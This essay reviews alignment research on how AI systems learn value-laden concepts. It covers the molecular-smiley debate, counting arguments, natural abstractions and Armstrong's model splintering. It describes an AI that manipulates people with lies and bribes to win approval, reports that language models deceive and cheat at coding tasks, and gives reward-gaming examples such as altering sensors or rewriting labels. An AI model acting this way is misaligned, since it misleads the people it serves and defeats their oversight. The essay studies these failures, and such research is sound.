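Moral philosophers have had their own dispute, which began without reference to AI, about the boundaries of concepts such as cruelty. They disagree about whether all cruel acts have something in common that can be stated without moral language. If cruel acts share no such feature, philosophers call the concept "shapeless".

Philosophers generally accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell pointed out that this doesn't guarantee any way of grouping the cruel acts together in non-moral terms. An outsider might then study a long list of cruel acts, described without moral words, and still be unable to tell which new acts are cruel. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes Margaret Little's illustration that it can be cruel to kick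 a dog, tease somebody who is easily hurt or leave a friend off a guest list, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not being cruel.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argued that there must be a pattern in the cases a word applies to. People have finite minds and learn a word from a limited number of cases, then apply it to new ones. The three philosophers thought this would be inexplicable unless the cases had something in common that learners could recognize. The pattern might be enormously complex and might consist of alternatives. For instance, perhaps no feature belongs to every game, but every game has at least one feature from a certain list.

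Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends shapelessness against its critics. Nobody has stated the pattern that supposedly unites the cases, even for "game", which is odd if it is simple enough for children to pick up. People may also learn by comparing new cases with typical ones. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, subjects identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins, which suggests that they made such comparisons and did not look for a feature common to all birds. Or the way people respond to the cases may be what unites them. Tsu's example is an elderly man who dresses in colourful clothes and dances for his even older parents. A Chinese onlooker sees filial piety, while a foreigner could watch the dance several times, notice everything the performances had in common, and still not see why anyone would call it that.

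The argument from finite learning proves that some finite procedure can sort acts into cruel and not cruel, since a human brain is finite and does this. But that procedure may depend on the person's own reactions to pain and humiliation, and a learner without those reactions would need a description of them. The argument therefore explains how one person can learn "cruel" from another, but it does not show that a very different learner would apply the word to new cases in the same way.

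Yudkowsky, for his part, has no need of shapelessness, since the rival concepts in his smile example are both easy to describe.

The strength of the shapelessness claim also matters. Väyrynen separates the modest claim that no descriptive pattern is part of the meaning of a moral word from the bolder claim that no inquiry, however thorough, would find such a pattern. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who refuses to split words like "cruel" into a description and an evaluation must also accept shapelessness, and offers shapelessness as one possible explanation of why outsiders could not learn to imitate a community's use of such words. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the bolder claim, and he doubts that the difficulty has anything special to do with values. "Painful" is hard to apply to new cases without already understanding it, and philosophers have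 notoriously struggled to define even "horse" in other terms. Image classifiers learn to recognise horses without a definition, so if he is right, the lack of one can't be what makes moral concepts hard for machines.

*The AI Control Problem in a wider intellectual context* attributes part of the difficulty of controlling AI to "thick" concepts, such as flourishing and autonomy, which both describe and evaluate. According to the paper, people can often tell whether a computer has respected what is good, but they can't write out the steps for doing so. This is an argument against programming an AI with explicit rules. If anything, it favours Hibbard's idea of training on examples, because people are good at recognising cases.

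### Questions people can answer and questions they cannot

Yudkowsky uses the molecular smiley and the Terri Schiavo case to support the same conclusion, but they pose different problems. Almost anyone would immediately reject a plan to fill the galaxy with molecular smileys in place of people, so in the smiley case the trainers have an answer that they failed to convey to the AI. One more label, an explanation, or a good enough understanding of people might supply that answer, and an AI that answered differently would be mistaken.

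Well-informed people disagreed about Schiavo for years. Yudkowsky says that for most borderline cases people "would have to engage in full-fledged moral arguments", and adds in *Unnatural Categories* that such arguments can change their values as well as clarify them. Until people have had the argument, then, there may be no answer for an AI to get right or wrong. The Greeks' labelled pictures do lack the information, but the problem is not limited to pictures. If someone had described Schiavo's condition to the Greeks and asked them directly, they might have disagreed about it too.

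An AI that takes one side of a human disagreement is easily confused with one that misunderstands human beings. *Value-laden* describes programmers who train an AI on the concept "person" and forget to include a cryonically suspended brain, frozen in the hope that future technology can revive it. By many measures, such a brain is more like a rock than like a living woman, so the AI may well classify it as a non-person. According to the article, anyone who wants to avoid harming sapient life has to presume that the brain is a person until proven otherwise. Plenty of people would presume that it is a corpse, and an AI that agreed with them would be taking their side rather than misunderstanding human beings.

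Yudkowsky mentions that an AI could handle unsettled cases cautiously, by avoiding them or by treating anyone who might be a person as one. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes the difficulty as philosophical, because it regards philosophy as central to how people extend their concepts to new contexts. Armstrong later proposed his own procedures. But human skill may also fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), some philosophers think of moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances. An AI can't overcome this limit by predicting what people would say. A perfect prediction of the family's views on removing Schiavo's feeding tube would have been that her husband would say yes and her parents would say no.

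## The reply that a capable learner will draw the human boundary

Hibbard thought a machine that was good enough at learning could classify smiles as people do without sharing their values. He therefore claimed in the 2006 emails that molecular smiley faces would not fool a superintelligence.

This reply deserves more credit than it got. To recognise smiles better than people do, a machine would presumably have to match people's considered judgements more often than a typical person does, so it would be odd for it to fail on a case that a child gets right.

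Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that telling two photographs apart, which a program can do by comparing their pixels, is much easier than grouping them as people would. He thought the right grouping seemed obvious to Hibbard only because Hibbard was applying his own values. In Yudkowsky's view, Hibbard thought it stupid to count a molecular smiley as a smile, when it was only undesirable. That may be true of Hibbard, but it doesn't show that a machine would get the case wrong, since it could learn that people find the classification stupid, whatever their reasons.

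### Shane Legg's objection

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, made a better case for Hibbard's conclusion in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal, but argued that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. In his view, a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces because someone had given it that goal, but not because it had confused smiling faces with happy people.

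Legg thought the tank network in the story failed because its makers trained it from scratch on a few photographs that shared a bias. He thought a superintelligence would learn from a vast range of sources and so form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, which even people struggle to define. He suspected that its makers could then open up its "brain", find these concepts and make them its goals without much difficulty.

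Yudkowsky objected that Legg was writing as if the world contained one correct set of categories for the AI to find. Some categories help with prediction, but people need others only because of what they care about. If Yudkowsky saw a motorcyclist weaving through fast traffic without a helmet, he would think the rider needed one. He would think this because he cares whether people live. The thought would not improve his predictions, since he would expect the rider to carry on without a helmet.

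He granted that an AI with other aims would want to know what humans approve of. But it would need only the category "whatever gets humans to say yes", which includes bribes, lies and arguments with unnoticed flaws. It would have no reason to pick out what people would approve of if they knew the facts and had time to think. He compared this to manipulating Bob, who believes that a locked safe contains a diamond. The manipulator needs to know about Bob's belief, but the diamond is irrelevant as long as Bob can't open the safe.

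Legg replied that people are "swimming in this sea of morals every day". Soap operas, political debates and a friend's phone call about a break-up are full of moral judgements, and nobody can explain human behaviour without understanding them. He had learned from the story of Socrates that hemlock is poisonous, without ever seeing the plant. A machine could learn about right and wrong in the same way, including how ideas about them vary between people and cultures. This knowledge would be useful even to a machine whose goal was to eliminate humanity.

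By this point their claims barely conflicted. Legg was claiming only that human morality "as it currently is" is a natural category for a machine surrounded by people, while Yudkowsky's diamond stands for what people would conclude after long reflection. The molecular smiley supports Legg, because people reject it at once and a good predictor of people would know that. The Schiavo case is more like the diamond, but the comparison works only while the safe stays shut. People do reflect and change their minds, so an AI that had to predict them for decades would have a reason to work out where their arguments lead. Yudkowsky allowed for this, but he expected an unfriendly AI to wipe people out before it mattered. He also thought programmers might need only a short further step to get from a predictive model of people to an idealised morality.

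### Networks do not choose concepts at random

Legg did not explain how a learner would come to prefer the right abstractions. Researchers have since trained many networks, and some critics now use the results to challenge counting arguments in general. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds to the argument that training will probably produce AIs that fake good behaviour, because more possible goals would lead an AI to fake it than to behave well sincerely. This is a different counting argument from Yudkowsky's. Belrose and Pope reply that an argument of the same form would lead to the false conclusion that networks always memorise their training examples and fail on new ones.

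In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999^100,000,000 ways of assigning a sum to every pair. That number has about 430 million digits. Training on 992 correct additions rules out most of these assignments, but the number of assignments left is only about 4,000 digits shorter. Nearly all the remaining assignments get almost every other addition wrong. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, no network would learn to add, yet networks do learn to add pairs they have not seen.

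Networks can represent bad rules that fit their training examples, but ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues tested this by rewarding networks for doing badly on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks classified their training examples almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest. Many of them had internal settings close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5 per cent of the test examples right, which suggests that ordinary training could easily have found the bad rules.

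Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the same objection in a much later comment on Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*. He called the post's counting arguments wrong "or at least irrelevant". He thought Yudkowsky had worried too much about how many rules a learner could express and had been too pessimistic about inductive biases.

"Irrelevant" seems the better word. Yudkowsky had written that learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias, and the addition example supports him by showing that networks have a strong bias, which often suits us. But the test additions came from the same source as the training ones, so the example doesn't show that the bias suits us in unfamiliar cases. Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning must generalise as people want, or it would not be economically useful. That is good evidence about the cases that businesses meet. They also cite John Miller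 and colleagues, who found that performance on training data predicts performance on test data that looks fairly different. This is closer to what Hibbard needs, though a galaxy of molecular smileys would differ from the training data much more than those test data did.

Belrose and Pope discuss a similar puzzle about frogs, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Natural selection cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots, because in a frog's world the black dots are usually flies. Belrose and Pope answer that no fact about the frog is precise enough to settle which it aims at, and that evolution only has to produce animals that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This answer is sensible for frogs, but it is less reassuring for a machine that could make black dots that are not flies, because the two aims would then lead to different behaviour.

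A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, explains the trouble with even weights using Bertrand's paradox, which shows that "random" has no definite meaning until someone describes the process of choosing. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, a straight line joining two points on that circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

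The post's author still thinks counting provides some evidence, which Belrose and Pope deny, but would rather study how training selects. In the discussion below the post, the author points out that very few of the possible DNA sequences for a creature as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs.

### A learner that prefers simple rules

The three-attribute example shows the effect a definite bias can have. The learner restricted to "and" rules had four rules left after the first labels. Suppose it also prefers simple rules, and halves a rule's weight for each attribute added to "smile-shaped". The trainers then show it one life-size smiling statue and label it "not a smile".

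| Rule | Weight | Probability before the statue | Probability after the statue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile-shaped | 1 | 4/9 | 0 |
| Smile-shaped and human-sized | 1/2 | 2/9 | 0 |
| Smile-shaped and living | 1/2 | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| Smile-shaped, human-sized and living | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

The molecular smiley counts as a smile only under the simplest rule, so it has a 4/9 chance of counting before the learner sees the statue's label. As in the unweighted example, that one label is enough to rule out the smiley, even though the learner has never seen one. This is a small example of what Hibbard hoped for, and it also works on a larger scale. With a hundred attributes there are 2^100 such rules, but a hundred near misses, each lacking a single attribute, would be enough to identify the right one.

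The bacterial colony in the shape of a smile is living but tiny. Its chance of counting stayed at 2/3 after the learner saw the statue's label, because the statue was human-sized and its label gave no information about whether size matters. This learner could reject every molecular smiley that trainers tested it on and would probably still accept a galaxy of smiling bacteria.

The preference for simple rules also makes the original mistake more likely, because each requirement in a rule excludes something, and a learner that avoids requirements excludes less. If the learner weighted the four rules equally, the molecular smiley would have a 25 per cent chance of counting. If each added attribute cut a rule's weight to a tenth, the chance would be 83 per cent. Whether a bias helps therefore depends on the concept the trainers want and the near misses they think to show the learner.

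### The chess analogy

Yudkowsky misjudged at least one inductive bias. He used "magical categories" to mean simple words that people expect to stand in for an entire AI design. To ridicule the idea, he asked why nobody builds a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves and having it generate "winning" ones. He wrote that people in the 1950s had thought AI might be that simple, but they were wrong.

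Eight years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at Go, a game that had been harder for computers than chess. One of its networks learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. That network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program, without looking ahead. AlphaZero later learned both Go and chess from self-play alone. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, now uses a neural network to judge positions, and ChessGPT, a language model trained on records of games, plays by continuing the record. Taken literally, the analogy has failed. Turner thought this damaged the whole essay, because the "simple little words" had turned out to work.

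One can reply that AlphaGo needed to search through future moves to reach its full strength, and that its successors generated their own games instead of learning from a fixed set. This defends what Yudkowsky's passage literally says but not much of what he meant, because he plainly doubted that networks could learn such a complicated category.

A better defence is that the rules of chess supply reliable labels, because they determine who has won a finished game, however strange the position. A program can therefore try out odd positions against itself, see who wins and correct its network, millions of times, without asking anyone. No rulebook supplies labels for molecular smileys. On this reading, chess engines show that a network can learn a very intricate boundary from plentiful and reliable labels, but not that it will extend a value-laden concept correctly to cases nobody has labelled.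 But if chess differs from human values in this way, it was a poor analogy from the start, and the failure at chess in the 1950s was never evidence that learning values would fail.

### Natural abstractions

Learners might also agree because the world makes some concepts much more useful than others. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, developed this idea into the natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything that is relevant to distant parts of the world, that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

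A gear, for example, contains a vast number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox you need only the angle the gear has turned through. Similarly, when balls bounce around in a box, any slight uncertainty about their positions grows until nobody can say where a particular ball is, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Physicists use these quantities to describe a gas, and a Martian physicist would presumably use them too.

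If the hypothesis is true, an AI will form most of our concepts without special effort, and its makers will be able to specify them precisely. Wentworth presented it as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. He proposed to simulate physical systems in detail, calculate what information survives at a distance, and check whether people recognise that information and whether different learners find it. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review that also wrote out proofs of several of the programme's theorems, criticised its progress, methods and relevance to alignment. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, abstraction is still the main focus of the research because most otherwise promising alignment plans get stuck on it. In the plan's final step, much as in Legg's suggestion, researchers look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and point the AI at it.

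The hypothesis would rule out "grue" and nearly all the arbitrary sets of images in Yudkowsky's count, but it is less clear that it would settle the smile case. "Smiling person" and "smile-shaped thing" are both compact, useful concepts that people already have, so a learner could have both and still attach the trainers' labels to the wrong one. Wentworth's claim also concerns the things people's values are about, such as trees, cars and other people, and it does not follow that the values themselves are natural abstractions. A learner could share our exact concepts of breathing and thinking and still have no view about which of them determined whether Terri Schiavo was alive.

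### Whether different networks converge

Researchers can look for this kind of agreement by comparing networks. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text.

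The study used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, it took the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to the picture's own caption according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Matches were more common with better language models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the reported convergence was an artefact of network size. Larger networks produce longer lists of numbers, which makes them more similar by chance on some measures. They also have more layers, which gives researchers more opportunities to find a good match. The researchers estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which captions went with which pictures.

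After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure. The correlation between ability and similarity in nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. So better language models match vision models more closely on which things are close together, but there is little evidence that they also match them more closely on how far apart things are.

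Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used the same 1,024 pictures and captions but looked for their neighbours in a collection of 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. In a small collection, both models may match a car with another car because nothing is closer, whereas in a large one the vision model might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The test is demanding, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept their agreement as the collection grew. Stronger language models and richer captions did not close the gap between pictures and text.

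Other tests from 2026 suggest that the amount of agreement depends on what researchers compare. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) studied models of electrical brain activity recorded while six people watched a television series. The models that captured more of the activity were more similar to language models in their overall arrangement, but they were not consistently more similar to vision models. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much vision models agree about individual images and shows that choosing images by this measure changes how well vision and language models match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably.

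These results support Legg on broad categories. A model that has learned from enough pictures or text will have something close to our concepts of a car, a face and probably a smile. But the dispute is about boundaries, and there the results offer little support, because an average over ordinary images is almost no guide to how a network would treat a strange one. A molecular smiley resembles a smile in shape and hardly anything else, so models that give different weight to shape could easily classify it differently. They might still agree, since Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 which found that networks can behave alike even when their internal representations don't match.

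These networks also learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, which may be why they agree. This would not be a problem for Hibbard, who only needed machines to agree with people, whatever the reason, but it weakens the case that any sufficiently capable intelligence would form our concepts.

### Is "good" a natural abstraction?

Some people now apply the hypothesis to morality. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, debated this with Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects to help people coordinate on slowing AI development. In their published conversation, *Dialogue*, davidad argues that some time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good". He means that they came to understand goodness itself and stopped just echoing human opinions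 about it. He thinks the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent, and that models learn moral concepts in the process.

This was a big change of mind for davidad, who for several years had taken game-playing systems such as AlphaZero as strong evidence that an AI could be a brilliant strategist with no morality. Ivan Vendrov, who thinks davidad understands existential risk from AI better than almost anyone, found the new position "quite strange and under-discussed". In another conversation, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad told Vals that scaled-up language models would probably not kill everyone.

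Alfour replied that no human or machine has discovered a natural abstraction of good. He said that people reason tolerably about situations close to their experience and fail badly outside them, and that language models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt and regularly try to deceive him. davidad conceded that the models deceive, and blamed this partly on training that rewards cheating at coding tasks and partly on hostile instructions. He compared the models to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in exams.

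They then argued about what moral knowledge would look like if it existed. davidad suggested that morality might resemble computing integrals, where a simple idea underlies many techniques, most of which aliens would also discover. Alfour answered that, if so, we would have a standard definition of morality and whole classes of moral problems with agreed solutions. davidad pointed out that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and offered the rights to life and property, the rule of law and animal welfare as early results in morality. Alfour thought the many qualifications attached to those rights showed how poorly people understand them.

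The weak point in davidad's case is the evidence. He says his confidence returned from talking to language models about the subject, and that question-and-answer tests do not capture what he has in mind at all. He also says people with more than a thousand hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours. Alfour worried that so much conversation with a model reshapes a person's own judgement, which would make that judgement unreliable as evidence. However, davidad also expects the classic moral dilemmas to be largely dissolved by 2032, a prediction that others can partly check.

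Alfour can accept that models predict human moral opinions well, because he thinks it is easier for them to "understand our understanding of Good" than to understand good. This is close to what Yudkowsky told Legg in 2008. The difference between the two kinds of understanding matters most when circumstances change. On abortion, davidad put almost no moral weight on the first few weeks of pregnancy and a very heavy weight on the period after a fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour doubted that survival could mark a moral boundary, since a machine able to incubate a three-month fetus would make survival possible earlier without obviously changing the moral question. davidad thought the machine would change that question.

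## Model splintering, or what happens when a concept's features come apart

Alfour's incubator would separate how developed a fetus is from whether it could survive outside the womb. The two have so far gone together, so a moral rule about one has worked much like a rule about the other, and few people have needed to decide which one they meant. In 2020 Armstrong named this kind of problem "model splintering". It happens when a person or an AI moves to a new model of the world in which a concept or goal from the old model is no longer well defined.

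He later gave a small example in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). An AI learns from pictures of people, with "happy" written across those who are smiling and "sad" across those who aren't. These labels determine the AI's reward, the score it tries to maximise. Then it gains the ability to change the writing, and it produces unsmiling faces marked "happy". Nobody had needed to specify whether the reward was for the faces or the words, because the two had always matched.

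### A model as features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong wanted a definition of "model" broad enough to cover Newtonian mechanics, the gas laws and whatever picture of the world an AI builds. In each, knowing some facts lets you deduce others, at least with some probability. He therefore describes a model as a triple, M = {F, E, Q}.

F is the set of features, the properties the model tracks, such as the pressure of a gas or the colour of an object. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. Newtonian mechanics works for a thrown ball but not for a particle moving near the speed of light, so the particle lies outside its E. Q is a probability distribution, which turns what you know into predictions. If E1 and E2 are sets of environments, Q(E1 | E2) is the probability that the actual environment is in E1, given that it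 is in E2. The triple (F, E, Q) does not describe the world as it really is, because neither people nor AIs have direct access to that.

A second model, M′ = {F′, E′, Q′}, is a refinement of M if it covers every situation that M covered and does at least as well there. Armstrong makes this precise with a map, q, which takes each environment in D, a subset of E′, to the old environment it corresponds to. Every old environment must have at least one counterpart in D, and may have several if the new model makes distinctions that the old one did not. E′ may also contain environments outside D that the old model did not cover.

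To compare predictions, you match the old model's Q(E1 | E2) with the new model's Q′(q⁻¹(E1) | q⁻¹(E2)), where q⁻¹(E1) is the set of all new environments that q maps into E1. M′ is a refinement if its predictions are at least as good as the old model's, by some standard that combines accuracy and simplicity.

Armstrong's example is the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount in the same way for every gas. It predicts a pressure of about 24.9 bar for one mole of any gas in a one-litre vessel at 300 kelvin. The van der Waals equation also accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, and it predicts about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. Here q ignores which gas is in the vessel, so it maps both of these environments to the same environment in the old model.

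This refinement need not change anyone's goals. An engineer can still aim to keep the pressure below 20 bar, because pressure remains a feature of the new model.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong uses two imaginary objects from Yudkowsky to show how a goal can splinter. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night and contain palladium. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Suppose an AI's first model has only two features, colour and texture, and its reward is the number of red objects. The AI then adds shape and glow to the model.

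The reward now has to carry over to the new model. Armstrong calls a new reward function R′ a refactoring of the old one, R, if the two agree wherever the old model applied, so that R′(e) = R(q(e)) for every environment e in D. Counting red objects is a refactoring, and so is counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, because all of these pick out the same things among ordinary rubes and bleggs. Any weighted mixture of the four is also a refactoring if the weights add up to 1, even if some are negative.

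| Reward for each object | Rube | Blegg | Red, furred, dark cube | Blue, smooth, dark cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A quarter each for red, smooth, cube and dark | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Cube, plus half each for smooth and dark, minus red | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

Armstrong uses the reward in the bottom row to show that an AI could get colour backwards and still match every human label. An AI that maximised this reward could double its score by painting its rubes blue.

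The extra features cause no problems while every object is an ordinary rube or blegg. Finer distinctions of colour would cause none either, as long as the reddish-purple objects were rubes in every other way. But when Armstrong places a single red, furred cube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, "red" and "smooth" give different totals. The furred cube lies outside D, so the old reward does not determine which total is right.

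Armstrong says that a refinement splinters a reward function if the reward has no single natural refactoring in the new model. He extends this to features by saying that a feature splinters if a reward for having it would splinter. For example, special relativity splinters the Newtonian idea of total rest mass. In Newtonian physics, a system's mass is the sum of its parts' masses, but in relativity the system's rest mass can differ from the sum of its parts' rest masses, so a physicist has to say which one "total" refers to.

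### The work done by "natural"

The definition would be useless without the word "natural". Suppose the new object is a perfect rube, down to the palladium. The rule "count the red objects, except that one" matches the old reward throughout the old model but differs from "count the red objects" on the new rube. One can build a rule like this, similar to Goodman's "grue", for any new object, or for the same objects a few seconds later, so every reward would splinter all the time.

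Armstrong therefore counts only natural refactorings, roughly those that can be stated simply in terms of the new features. He admits that his full definition has many caveats and "weaselly terms". "Simply" might mean that a short computer program can express the rule, but then Goodman's point about basic terms applies. Armstrong notes that it matters a great deal whether a new feature is temperature or divergence from standard temperature. Someone also has to decide how far two refactorings may disagree before it counts, so splintering is a matter of degree.

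A natural refactoring may also be wrong. A commenter on Armstrong's account imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A good sorting robot should leave them there, so the right rule is "sort every rube except that one", which has the form Armstrong wanted to exclude. The exception is right because of the manager's purpose, which can't be inferred from the rube's own features.

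To this extent, the formalism restates the 2008 problem. The eight rules that fitted the smile learner's labels were eight refactorings, and a standard of naturalness is an inductive bias. If an AI classed only "smile-shaped" as natural, it would detect no splintering when it encountered its first molecular smiley and would continue with full confidence.

But the learner's task is easier in Armstrong's formalism. Yudkowsky's learner had to pick the right rule, whereas Armstrong's only has to detect that two reasonable rules no longer agree, which it can do without sharing anyone's values. "Smile-shaped" and "smile-shaped and living" are both short rules, and they classify the molecular smiley differently. A learner that kept both rules could therefore detect the ambiguity before making any molecular smileys.

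This can work even for a feature that neither the AI nor its trainers had noticed during training. Suppose the AI discovers only after training that objects have metal inside. If it works out that all its training rubes contained palladium, and then finds that many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium, it can tell that its old reward was ambiguous.

Many things never vary in training. Armstrong points out that an AI trained to tell happy humans from sad ones might replace people with humanoid robots, because neither group included robots. The training examples also included no one who lived on Mars or was born in the twenty-third century. An AI would find splintering everywhere if it treated every such constant as a possible part of "happy human", but it would fail to notice the change from humans to robots if it ignored them all. The standard of naturalness has to distinguish the constants that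 matter from those that don't, and Armstrong's account does not supply a standard that can.

### Whether the world changed or the model did

Koen Holtman, who had written a paper on related failures, objected that Armstrong was conflating going out of distribution, which happens to a classifier, with refining a model, which a learning system does to itself. Holtman imagined training a classifier on pictures of black cats and white dogs, so that it learns to tell them apart by colour. If someone then shows it white cats and black dogs, it is out of distribution and makes mistakes, but its features and probabilities are the same as before. He added that in most learning systems, including most deep neural networks, the set of features never changes.

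Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since whatever helps with one might help with the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. To keep a system from going out of distribution, you might improve its surroundings or have it detect when they change, but to prevent a dangerous refinement, you would alter the learning system. He agreed that once something had gone wrong, the remedies, such as switching the agent off, might be much the same. Armstrong replied that he was most interested in what an agent could do for itself, ideally while staying on, when it suspected it was out of distribution.

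The cats-and-dogs example technically fits Armstrong's definitions. He counts a change as a refinement if the features stay the same and only the set of environments grows, as when a system leaves training for a wider world. However, only an outside observer would describe the classifier this way. The classifier never compares an old model with a new one, so it does not detect that "black" and "cat-shaped" no longer occur together. Holtman's distinction therefore matters to anyone who hopes to use splintering as an alarm, because an AI needs some record of its old model to make the comparison.

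Later work uses the broader sense. *CoinRun* (2023) defines model splintering as a change in the environment that makes old concepts invalid. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) uses "value splintering" for a goal that fails because a correlation in the training data no longer holds. It lists changes in the environment or in the agent's capabilities as possible causes.

Holtman also suggested avoiding splintering altogether by defining the reward using only features that every later model will keep, namely the agent's sensor readings and motor commands. This would keep the reward well defined, but not necessarily tied to what people want. *Concept Extrapolation* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to lower the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. The AI can achieve this by interfering with the sensors. The meaning of "sensor reading" stays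 clear, but the readings no longer reflect what is in the air.

### From one imperfect model to the next

Many theoretical proposals for safe AI start from an ideal agent and then try to approximate it. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical construction that considers every program that could be producing its observations and updates their probabilities after each observation. Armstrong thinks this approach overlooks the most important moment, when a change in the agent's model of the world leaves its goal without a clear meaning. AIXI would have no trouble moving from classical physics to quantum mechanics, but nothing in its calculations would distinguish the update that made its goal unclear from any other update.

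Armstrong also argues that in ethics there is no ideal to approximate. Moral realists hope to discover a complete system of morality, and their opponents hope to construct one, but nobody has one that a programmer could put into an AI. People start with a partial list of moral rules of thumb and extend it when something new turns up. They can often recognise a better extension without knowing what a perfect one would be, and Armstrong wants AIs to work the same way.

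This also makes the task easier, because a moral theory that holds in our universe is easier to find than one that holds in every possible universe. For instance, we may never need to know how to treat a race of willing slaves if we never create one. Similarly, a sorting robot doesn't need a theory of what a rube is if it can handle the odd objects that reach it. An ideal can also turn out to be too narrow if its designers ruled out something that later proves possible, such as time travel.

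Many sensible steps could lead to a result that nobody would have chosen, as one of Armstrong's own examples shows. In training, every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg, and the AI has a feature for colour but none for shape. It then moves into a wider world where colour and shape vary independently. Since it still has no feature for shape, "count the red objects" is the only natural way to extend its reward. When it later adds a feature for shape, its reward already counts red objects in a world that contains red eggs, so again there is only one natural extension.

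Each step looks fine, but comparing the final model directly with the training model shows that "count the red objects" and "count the cubes" were equally good readings of the original reward. An AI that only compared its latest model with the previous one would settle on red without detecting the ambiguity. Armstrong therefore recommends that AIs check for splintering against the model of the training environment, rather than only against neighbouring models. In the discussion under a more recent post, *Value generalisation 2*, he borrows a distinction from numerical mathematics, where small errors at each step can add up to a large one, and says that proper generalisation should limit the total error as well as the error at each step.

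### Poorly expressed preferences and undefined ones

Suppose people want an AI to put one Lego block on top of another, and it flips the block over instead. They can see at once that this is wrong. Their preference was clear but they didn't express it fully, so the AI needs more feedback. In other cases people are themselves out of distribution, and their preference is undefined. Armstrong wants to separate the two kinds of case because in the second, the AI needs some way of resolving the ambiguity as well as more feedback.

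In the formalism, the human also has a model and a reward function, so a refinement can splinter the AI's reward alone or the human's as well. The molecular smiley splinters only the AI's reward, while Terri Schiavo's condition splintered the human concept too.

Armstrong thinks this has happened to moral concepts throughout history. He imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Homer's contemporaries would have felt that honour was a single, definite thing, but the word has since covered reputation, personal integrity, chastity, vengeance and the right to go first. He thinks gender is splintering now. In middle-class England before 1870, someone who wore dresses in public almost certainly could not vote and, if married, could not own property. You can infer much less from someone's gender today.

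Armstrong expects happiness to splinter next. A happy person today usually has friends, good health, interesting thoughts, continuous experience and a sense of identity. Armstrong says there is no answer yet to whether a being without continuous experience or a sense of identity could be happy, and that people will have to choose one. Their choice would be limited, though, because he thinks it is already clear that statues of happy people and stories about them should not count.

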